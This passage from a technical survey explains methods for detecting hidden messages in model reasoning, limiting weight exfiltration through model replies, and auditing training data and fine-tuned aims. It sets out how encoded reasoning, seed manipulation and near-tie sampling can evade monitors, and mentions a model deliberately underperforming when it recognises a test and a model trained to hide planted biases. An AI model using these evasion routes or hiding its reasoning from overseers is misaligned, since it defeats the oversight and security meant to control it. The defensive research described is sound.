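Paraphrasing is another way to avoid needing a reference. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has looked for encoded reasoning by fine-tuning a base model on a trained model's reasoning and, separately, on paraphrases of it. If the base model learns less from the paraphrases, the original wording may have contained something useful that they lost. But a clumsy paraphrase can produce the same result by dropping a legitimate step of the argument. A code can also survive paraphrasing, as many of Shportko's colours did. Even if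 the original wording contains a code, the base model may not learn to use it from the fine-tuning examples.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues suggest detecting hidden messages by watching what readers do with a text instead of judging the text itself. Only a reader who can decode a hidden message can use it, so the text should help that reader more than it helps others.

They call the reader who may know the code the receiver. When the worry is that a model hides its own reasoning, the receiver is the same model, reading back what it wrote. The other reader is the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. An auditor sets both of them a task with known answers, first without the message and then with it, and computes

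benefit to a reader = best average score with the message − best average score without it

steganographic gap = benefit to the receiver − benefit to the sentinel

normalised gap = steganographic gap / benefit to the receiver

Suppose the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The benefits are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's benefit gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel gets only a quarter of the benefit the receiver gets. A gap of zero means the message helps both readers equally.

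Anwar and colleagues call the benefit generalised V-information. Like ordinary V-information, it is based on the best result that any reader in a stated class could achieve, but the auditor can choose any scoring rule. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer, the two measures are the same. Likelihood can therefore still be used to measure how well a reader predicts the answer, rather than how surprising the message is.

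#### Tests with simulated codes

Because models weren't yet good at steganography, Anwar and colleagues built the codes themselves. In the simplest test, the receiver saw a model's reasoning in plain English, while the sentinel saw it with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the receiver and sentinel were the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all of them.

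A second test used code words that some of the models had learned in training. The models had to follow a series of coin flips and say which side ended up on top. One model had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could use "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A third had learned no code.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knows four code words | Knows none | 0.92 |
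| Knows two code words | Knows none | 0.70 |
| Knows four code words | Knows two | 0.29 |

The sentinel lacks two of the receiver's code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different. A sentinel that already has "Sun" and "Moon" can probably infer the rest from context. The auditor therefore has to measure what the sentinel can infer, not just count the code words it lacks.

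The third test was closer to a real attack. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input. The auditing task was to find that input from the encoded reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller when the sentinel was another GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model, perhaps because models from the same family have similarities that help them decode each other's ciphers.

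The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of sentinel. Rot13 does not change digits, so a sentinel could still solve mathematical problems from encoded reasoning that contained the numbers. The gap therefore stayed near zero, and an auditor who checked only the answers to the problems would have found nothing hidden. The gap rose sharply on the same reasoning when the task was to spot remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode", which Anwar and colleagues had inserted into some of the texts.

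The gap should shrink if the sentinel gets better at reading the code. Letting the sentinel reason for longer did reduce the gap on coin flips, and its reasoning showed that it had worked out the code words more often. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to paraphrase the encoded reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the text clearer to the sentinel, so a monitor could use a paraphraser like this as a translator.

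#### When the gap misleads

A test that compares how well different models can read a signal can miss a harmful one that all of them can read. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Anwar and colleagues penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants. About 90% of its decisions matched the biased labels, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses alone. An untrained copy of the model could read the tone just as well, so the test found no positive gap between the two. The summaries therefore weren't steganographic by the researchers' definition, but a bank worried about discrimination would still want to know about them.

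That test also shows a weakness in the formula, which compares the readers' gains rather than their final accuracy. With the summaries, both readers made the correct loan decision 88% of the time, but the normalised gap was −1. The receiver had gained 11 percentage points, so the sentinel must have gained about 22 from a lower starting point. The formula could also miss a real code. If a message takes the receiver from 70% to 90% and a weaker sentinel from 50% to 70%, the gap is zero, although the receiver ends up 20 points ahead.

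A sentinel less capable than the model being tested can also produce a positive gap when there is no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a hidden message. Strong sentinels may be hard to find for the most capable model available, since no trusted model would match it.

Tailor and colleagues show how much models can differ at decoding hidden messages. They gave three models the same 158 texts and the same decoding instructions, which didn't mention that the messages were encoded in word lengths. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had written nearly all the texts, recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. In another set of 72 texts, explaining where to look raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57. An auditor who used Gemini as the receiver and Claude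 as the sentinel would have found a very large gap, much of it due to Gemini's familiarity with its own way of hiding messages.

Decoding by the receiver isn't reliable evidence either. Tailor and colleagues found 168 texts out of 7,200 in which a simple program could extract the message but the decoder model had missed it. When they changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 other texts, Gemini still gave the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times. Its answers seem to have depended on which phrases were likely as well as on the code. In an audit, missed messages would lead to underestimating the receiver's benefit, while filling in likely phrases could lead to overestimating it.

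The method also depends on three conditions: the auditor must be able to intercept a message and show it to both readers, scoring their responses must have no real-world consequences, and the message must affect those responses during the test. Written reasoning usually meets the first two conditions, but the test would miss an instruction that a model stores for use months later. A model that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose, which would shrink the receiver's benefit and hide the gap.

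In principle, the gap can reveal perfectly secure steganography, which no score based on the text alone can do, but none of these experiments tested it on a perfectly secure code. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening messages with cheap statistical tests and reserving their method for closer checks. That would save money on codes that those tests can detect, but perfectly hidden messages would pass the screening as often as ordinary text. The auditor would therefore also need to use the method on a random sample of the texts that pass.

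## Limiting how much data can leak through model output

A well-hidden message leaves no trace in the text, so some security researchers estimate how many bits model output could hide instead of trying to detect hidden messages. A company that keeps this number low enough doesn't have to catch every message.

The main worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. An attacker who takes over an inference server, a computer that runs the model for users, can hide pieces of the weights in replies to an accomplice who poses as a customer. This works even if the company has blocked every other way to get data out of the data centre, and the company can't close this route without shutting down the service. Its advantage is that the weights of a large model can fill terabytes, while a typical reply takes up a few kilobytes.

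### Blocking improbable output

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed having a small language model score everything that leaves the server, and blocking or flagging text with high perplexity. Weights converted directly into tokens would score about 17 bits per token, like random tokens, so the filter would easily catch them. The filter could also tolerate many false alarms, because even if the company let through 100 megabytes of flagged output a day, an attacker would need 20,000 days to move two terabytes that way.

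A commenter objected that attackers can hide data in the entropy of natural language. An attacker who controls the sampling can replace its random draws with hidden data, as in the four-token example, without changing the perplexity. The filter would then reduce the leak only from 17 bits per token to the entropy of ordinary output, perhaps one or two bits. The commenter suggested compressing the output and capping the number of bits that leave. If a small model can predict the text well, it can also compress it, and the cap limits the leak regardless of what the bits encode.

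Karvonen answered that the filter works best against an attacker who controls only some of the machines, and that a company could filter its output first and compress it afterwards. Karvonen also expected low-perplexity text to carry fewer hidden bits, but had no figures. This expectation is probably right, but a cap on compressed size already limits those bits, because the compressed size roughly equals the text's surprisal. The filter can also alert the company to a sudden batch of gibberish, which is worth investigating even if the cap would have limited the leak.

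### Capping and compressing replies

Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping the amount of data a data centre can send out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, February 2024). If the data centre's connection can send only a fixed number of bits during a model's lifetime, an attacker can't extract more than that through it, even with full control of the servers. Fitting normal service under the cap is difficult.

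Greenblatt imagines a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. The total output depends on how well the company can compress it:

| Bits per token | Total output | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no compression) | 1,600 terabytes | 16 times as large |
| 1 | 100 terabytes | the same size |
| 0.1 | 10 terabytes | one-tenth as large |

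Redwood Research's plan compresses the strong model's replies using a weaker model that the company wouldn't mind losing. One copy of the weaker model, inside the protected area, encodes the replies by arithmetic coding, and an identical copy outside decodes them. In an early experiment with small models, this compressed text to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought that reaching 0.1 bits would require further measures, such as training the strong model to write text that the weak one can predict. He gave the plan a 25% chance of cheaply preventing any theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

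That experiment used replies with no randomness. Random choices normally add to the compressed size, but the plan avoids most of this increase by having the outside computer choose the sampling seed. Both computers then have the same random draws in advance, so the inside computer only sends corrections for the differences between the two models. In the earlier coin example, a shared seed could in principle reduce the compressed size from 1.74 bits per toss to the KL divergence of 0.74 bits.

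In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B to compress real chatbot conversations to about 2.7 bits per token, without the shared-seed trick. They then trained small add-ons to the model for ten topics and automatically picked one for each text, which reduced the average to about 1.4 bits. Role-play took 0.75 bits per token and general chat 1.6. At 1.4 bits per token, Greenblatt's 8 billion books would still take 140 terabytes, more than the weights.

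Asking a model to rewrite its replies succinctly saves more bits. On competition mathematics, the rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals but had nearly twice as many bits per character, because the model had removed predictable phrases such as "Therefore". A perplexity filter would tend to flag the rewrites more often, even though they leave an attacker less room to hide data.

Decoding needs two identical models. If their probabilities differ even slightly, the receiver can decode one token wrongly and then lose the rest of the text. Extra correction bits can prevent this. In one test on 90 transcripts, a method that used them needed 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45.

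### Sending only ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a much tighter cap, in which the strong model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model writes the reply. If each reply uses ten answers, it can leak at most ten bits, so stealing a terabyte of weights would take at least 800 billion replies. This limit holds however good the answers are. The service's usefulness depends on how much of the strong model's ability the answers can convey.

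The GSM8K result described earlier comes from one of eight such tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weaker model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the stronger one. On problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, ten answers from Opus let Haiku solve 23% to 72% of them on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The table compares these results with the control, in which Haiku answered its own questions.

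| Benchmark | Problems | Solved with Opus's answers | Solved with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
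| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The control accounts for most of the gain on every benchmark. Opus's answers helped most in geometry, by 9 percentage points. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, so Haiku corrected its mistake without Opus pointing one out. Letting Opus write the questions too raised the MBPP figure to 51.5%, but those questions would also have to leave the data centre, and sending them would take far more than ten bits.

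Even the small advantage over the control may be overstated, because the paper is inconsistent about whether Opus could see the correct answers in this test. In a variant where Opus had to rely on its own solution and the questions could stop early, the average across the eight benchmarks was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% with Haiku alone. Limiting each reply to ten bits would make theft extremely slow, but so far those bits seem to convey little of the stronger model's ability.

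### Replaying a reply with its sampling seed

A company can also check whether the server sampled its tokens correctly by replaying the sampling with the same random seed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg and colleagues have a separate, trusted server compute the tokens that an uncompromised server would have sent.

One common way to sample a token is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one per token, as in arithmetic coding, and pick the token whose slice contains a number generated from the seed. Suppose token A has the slice from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, and C from 0.8 to 1. If the seed gives 0.62, an honest server sends B. A perplexity filter would rate A as less suspicious than B because A is more probable, even though an honest server would not send A with this seed.

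The trusted server reads the reply that the user received and checks each token given the actual tokens before it. If it generated its own reply instead, the two texts would diverge after one mismatch and the remaining tokens could no longer be compared. Reading a reply is also several times faster than generating one, and checking a random sample is enough. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

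#### Numerical noise

Honest servers don't always reproduce each other's tokens. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing at once. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, a tiny difference can also change which parts they use.

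This noise slightly moves the boundaries between slices. It makes no difference when the seed's number is well inside a slice, but two honest servers can disagree when the number is close to a boundary. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times. They found only one next token after about 95% of the different beginnings that appeared, compared with 99.8% for a Llama model on their own hardware. (These figures overstate the consistency, because a beginning that appeared in only one run could have only one continuation.)

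#### Fixed-seed likelihood

The fixed-seed sampling likelihood of a token is the probability that an honest server would send it, given the seed and this numerical noise. Rinberg and colleagues estimate it by centring a narrow bell curve on the seed's number and measuring how much of the curve falls inside the token's slice. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the example gives:

| Number from the seed | Token sent | Ordinary surprisal | Fixed-seed likelihood | Fixed-seed surprisal |
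|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | B | 1.74 bits | almost 1 | almost 0 bits |
| 0.62 | A | 1 bit | almost 0 | over 100 bits |
| 0.505 | B | 1.74 bits | 0.69 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.505 | A | 1 bit | 0.31 | 1.70 bits |

An attacker can hide data only where more than one token is plausible, as in the last two rows. Elsewhere, knowing the seed removes the randomness that made perfect steganography possible.

### From a threshold to a limit on the leak

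Suppose the company blocks any reply with a fixed-seed surprisal above τ bits per token. A reply of *L* tokens can pass only if its fixed-seed probability is at least 2^(−Lτ). By the same counting argument as for prompt filters,

number of replies that can pass ≤ 2^(Lτ)

hidden bits per reply ≤ Lτ

With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token reply can carry at most 50 hidden bits. An attacker who tried to send 60 random bits in that reply would have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. The theorem holds even if the attacker and the accomplice both know the seed.

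This argument favours the defender when the goal is to limit leaks through model output, because the attacker has to send trillions of bits. With prompt filters it favours the attacker, who needs only one prompt that works.

The theorem also limits the rate of false alarms, but that limit is useless in practice because it falls below 100% only when the threshold exceeds about 17 bits, the number needed to pick any token in the vocabulary. Rinberg and colleagues therefore had to measure false alarms on honest output. They also had only estimates of the fixed-seed likelihood, so they calculated the maximum leak by counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position. If it accepts four tokens, an attacker can send at most 2 bits at that position.

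#### The reported 200-fold slowdown

The researchers generated replies to 500 real user prompts with each of four open-weight models. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. To avoid treating all of these as attacks, they added a second check. A low-scoring token counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's roughly eight most probable tokens, and "dangerous" otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

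With both checks, an attacker could leak less than 0.5% of the maximum through Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights from a server that sends a terabyte of data a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The maximum of about 16 bits per token assumes an attacker who can send any token. A perplexity filter would already catch that attacker, so the comparison makes the method look stronger than it is. The remaining 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token. For an attacker who hides 1.4 bits per token in natural text (the compressed size of the chatbot conversations), the slowdown is closer to 17 times, which is still a large improvement over filtering alone.

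The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, for this result, but the body gives 10⁻² *per cent*, or 0.01%. The second is probably correct, since the paper's graphs show the rate as a percentage. The rate is the share of honest *tokens* labelled dangerous. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one such token, compared with over 99% at 1%.

### Adding up evidence across replies

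An alarm triggered by a single dangerous token would soon go off on any busy server. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr published a method for doing this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026).

The test starts from tokens that differ from the trusted replay. On honest servers, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, depending on the model, and 41% to 87% of replies contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence. The sampler in these experiments adds seeded noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Rounding can easily reverse a near-tie between the top two totals but is much less likely to reverse a wide gap, so the test also takes the size of the gap into account.

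The test keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. Suppose 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch at a wide gap. The test could multiply the total by 2.8 after each reply with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each reply without one. On an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the total has no tendency to grow on average. If an attack raises the share of such replies to 50%, the total typically grows by about 50% per reply and passes 200 after about 13 replies.

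The full test tracks seven gap sizes and averages the seven totals. It adjusts the multipliers using only earlier replies, and it raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 implies that an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rates, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

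#### What the test caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models. In the simpler attack, the attacker didn't know the seed and leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The test detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. But the 1,000 sequences for each setting were all resampled from the same 250 replies, so they aren't 1,000 independent tests.

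For comparison, the researchers turned the 2025 method into an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. It missed the simpler attack entirely because the attacker's tokens were always among the model's top choices. It also went off on nearly every honest sequence. This is expected because 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 70,000 tokens, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce about seven false alarms.

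An attacker who knows the seed can choose to use only near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The table shows how often the new test detected this attack within 250 replies, at three leak rates for each model.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
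| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. They had more honest mismatches at wide gaps, which made the attack harder to notice, though Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

How much a missed leak matters depends on what the attacker is trying to steal. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker who controlled every reply from a service producing 100 billion tokens a day would need about seven years to steal a terabyte of weights. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 30 typical replies.

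### What the defender has to trust

Replay limits leaks only if several other parts of the system are secure. Rinberg and colleagues assume that:

- the attacker hasn't compromised the trusted server, which also can't leak the weights itself;
- a tamper-proof log records every prompt, reply and seed, and no reply leaves without a matching prompt;
- the attacker can't predict or influence which replies the trusted server will check;
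- the attacker can't choose or bias the seeds;
- no data leaves by other routes, such as the timing of messages.

The assumption about seeds may be the easiest to overlook. An attacker who can influence which seeds are used can encode information in that choice, and every reply will still pass the check. The paper's main threat model allows outside attackers to set the seeds in their queries, but its appendix rules this out and warns that the guarantees are otherwise much weaker. A service that lets customers choose their own seeds may therefore lack the promised protection.

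The sequential test also requires the company to measure the normal rate of mismatches during a period when it knows the server is honest. If the hardware, software or mix of prompts later changes, the 1% limit on false alarms may not hold until the company measures that rate again.

Finally, replay only detects a server that departs from the model's normal behaviour. If the model has learned to leak secrets, like the models Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned, the trusted copy will produce the same tokens and the reply will pass.

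## Comparing two models to find memorised text and hidden training aims

To find out what a model learned in training, an auditor can compare it with a second model that had different training. Both models score the same text, and the auditor subtracts one surprisal from the other:

log-likelihood ratio = log₂ [T(text) / R(text)] = surprisal under R − surprisal under T

T is the target (the model under investigation) and R is the reference model. Common or simple text is easy for both models to predict, so its low surprisal cancels out in the comparison. The remaining difference mostly reflects what one model has learned and the other hasn't. The Binoculars score also uses two models, but to estimate how surprising a text should be.

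Here are three invented examples:

| Text | Surprisal under target | Surprisal under reference | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please do not hesitate to contact us" | 12 bits | 13 bits | 1 bit |
| A customer's name and phone number | 12 bits | 60 bits | 48 bits |
| A stranger's name and phone number | 60 bits | 60 bits | 0 bits |

A threshold on the target model's surprisal can't distinguish a stock phrase from a memorised customer record, because the target predicts both well. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities separates them, because the reference model also predicts the stock phrase but not the record. A random ten-digit number alone takes about 33 bits to encode, so if the target assigns a record containing one only 12 bits of surprisal, it was almost certainly trained on that record. A stranger's record is just as unusual, but its log-ratio is zero because neither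 model has learned it.

### Scores for spotting training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It matters for privacy, copyright and benchmarking. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions (test-set contamination) may score well by remembering the answers.

The simplest test flags any text whose surprisal (or "loss") is below a threshold. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found that this test had poor precision because GPT-2 gave many texts a spuriously high likelihood. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) notes that common texts can have very low perplexity without containing anything private. An easy benchmark question can likewise look memorised because it is predictable.

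Carlini and colleagues tried several corrections. One compares GPT-2 with a smaller version of itself, which has less capacity to memorise rare text. Another divides the text's perplexity by its size in bits after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. Zlib serves as a crude reference model that detects little besides repetition. A thousand identical letters have a low perplexity, but zlib also shrinks them to almost nothing, so the ratio doesn't suggest memorisation. A memorised phone number also has a low perplexity but barely compresses, so its ratio is low enough to suggest memorisation.

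Min-K%, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues' *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), needs no reference model. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a memorised text should contain fewer. If four tokens have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, the least probable half are the last two, and their average surprisal is 3.5 bits. Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4% in AUROC on WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles.

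### Matching the texts by date and topic

WikiMIA treats articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen. The newer articles also cover newer events, so a program can separate the two groups without using the language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr demonstrated this with a simple word-count classifier in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). The classifier caught 94.7% of the training articles at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published membership test, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Another paper titled *SoK*, which reviews membership inference, found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it checked. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a newer relative of Min-K%, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks.

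Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by comparing text that a partly trained model had already seen with text it was about to see. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the two sets should be similar. They tried six methods, including a loss threshold, the zlib ratio and Min-K%, on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. None had an AUROC significantly above 0.5.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) gives two possible reasons for such results. A model trained on a text once, among billions of others, may retain little trace of it. Texts outside the training data also overlap heavily with texts in it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. For example, a news story may be missing from the training data while a dozen near-copies are in it.

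Reference models can recover some of the signal, but this takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 reference models for each target on random halves of the same data. They then checked whether the target's loss on a text was more like that of models that had seen the text or models that hadn't. With one pass through the data, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained the model for two passes over half as much text.

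### Single documents and whole collections

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how a single exposure to a document affects a model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random to include in the training data. They then repeated the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's original run used the same data apart from the replaced text, so it served as the ideal reference model.

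The table shows how well different scores identified documents that the model had never seen before and that went in once.

| Score | Reference model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | none | 0.519 |
| Zlib ratio | none | 0.517 |
| Min-K% | none | 0.527 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | public checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | same original data in a different order | 0.745 |
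| Log-likelihood ratio | the original run | 0.767 |

So training did leave evidence that the scores without a reference model mostly missed, but it was weak. One exposure lowered a document's surprisal by an average of only 0.032 bits per token compared with its partner. Even with the ideal reference, the ratio detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong.

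Training on related documents also affects the ratio. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of training became more predictable by 0.061 bits per token, apparently because the model had trained on the other papers. Training on a particular paper added only 0.033 bits. A high ratio for one paper may therefore mean only that the model was trained on similar ones.

A test can combine evidence from several documents. With 13 matched pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the training data. With the earlier public checkpoint as the reference, it needed 87 pairs for the same chance. The same approach could test for contamination if a benchmark's creators had held back some comparable questions. But adding more documents doesn't help if they are poorly matched. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that weren't in the training data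 with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

#### The newest auditing framework

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) combines several scores. The method splits a document into passages and uses documents known to be in or out of the training data to learn each score's weight. It then ranks each passage against passages known to be unseen, and combines the ranks so that a few very suspicious passages can outweigh many ordinary ones. Finally, it compares the document's score with those of other unseen documents to set the false-positive rate.

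For fine-tuned models, the method can also use the model before fine-tuning as a reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends the same choice because it requires no extra training. The table compares the framework with a simple score, which is perplexity for the scientific papers and the log-likelihood ratio for the fine-tuning data.

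| Documents | AUROC, simple score | AUROC, framework | Caught at 1% false positives, simple score | Caught at 1% false positives, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (pretraining) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Synthetic web text (ten passes of fine-tuning) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 9.9% | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers (two passes) | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.5% | 53.5% |

The framework can also test a whole collection for training data, or list the individual documents likely to have been used while limiting the expected share of wrong entries in the list to 10%. When half the documents in a collection of 100 scientific papers came from the training data, it detected this essentially every time but listed fewer than 10% of the papers that had been used. For medical records, it listed about 75% of those used.

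The result on scientific papers needs some caution, because the unseen papers came from the validation and test splits of The Pile, Pythia's training collection. Wang and colleagues warn that these splits can differ from the training data when developers remove duplicates from only one of them, and a method that learns from labelled examples might learn that difference. The guarantee on false accusations also depends on suitable comparison documents. When Niu and colleagues used too many long answers as the medical comparison, the share of false accusations exceeded 10% in collections with few training records.

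### Diff Mining

Membership tests need a suspect text, but an auditor who wants to know what a fine-tuned model was trained to do may not have one. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look instead for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely in text unrelated to the training:

1. Take about 1,000 samples of ordinary web text and use the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
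2. At each position, run the original and fine-tuned models. Each gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, the raw score that the model later converts to a probability. Subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each token was recorded, and give the auditor a list of the most frequent ones.

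In one test, Kocher and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. The logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, even though the text came from random web pages. Such a change may never show up in conversation. If a token's probability rises from one in ten million to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it.

When a model has several training aims, the auditor can replace the counting with non-negative matrix factorisation. The auditor puts the largest increases in a table with a row for each position and a column for each token. The method then approximates the table as a combination of a few patterns, each a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one pattern contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming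 words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the training documents.

#### Logit differences and likelihood ratios

A model turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by their sum, Z. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is therefore its logit minus ln Z, and

ln [p_new(v) / p_old(v)] = (new logit of v − old logit of v) − (ln Z_new − ln Z_old)

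for any token v. The last bracket is the same for every token at that position. The logit difference is therefore the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. (Dividing the ratio by ln 2 converts it to bits.)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" by 3, the logit of "the" by 1, and ln Z by 1.2. The log-likelihood ratios are then 1.8 and −0.2, or about 2.6 and −0.3 bits. "The" became less probable even though its logit rose, but the gap between the two tokens is still 2 nats. Counting uses only the order of the tokens, so it gives the same list from logits and log-probabilities, as Kocher and colleagues point out. Matrix factorisation uses the size of each difference, so subtracting the change in ln Z can change its result.

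#### What it found

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted biases. Its developers had trained it on false claims about reward models (models that score answers during training), such as the claim that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide the biases. Diff Mining's list included "chocolate", "Kotlin", "atomic" and "decimal", and Kocher and colleagues matched its tokens to more than a third of the biases. Switching from English web pages to multilingual text also brought up colour words, which pointed to a bias about answers in Spanish.

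These tokens suggest topics to investigate, but an auditor would still have to work out what the model does with chocolate. The researchers also matched the tokens against an existing list of the model's biases. The list has 52 biases covering many programming languages and everyday subjects, so some matches for words like "math" could be coincidences. Running the method on a similar model without the biases would show how many matches occur by chance.

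Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the signal. Kocher and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on documents about cake baking, with up to two ordinary documents added for each. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that compares the models' internal states. An AI agent that investigated the models also did better with Diff Mining's list. But the ordinary text also affected the list, and in many cases pornographic words moved up it.

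### Are the test models too easy?

The researchers who developed the earlier method had already warned that narrowly trained models are unrealistic tests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models trained on subjects such as false facts or bad medical advice. An AI agent that saw the differences in internal states identified the general aim of 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat with them identified 39%.

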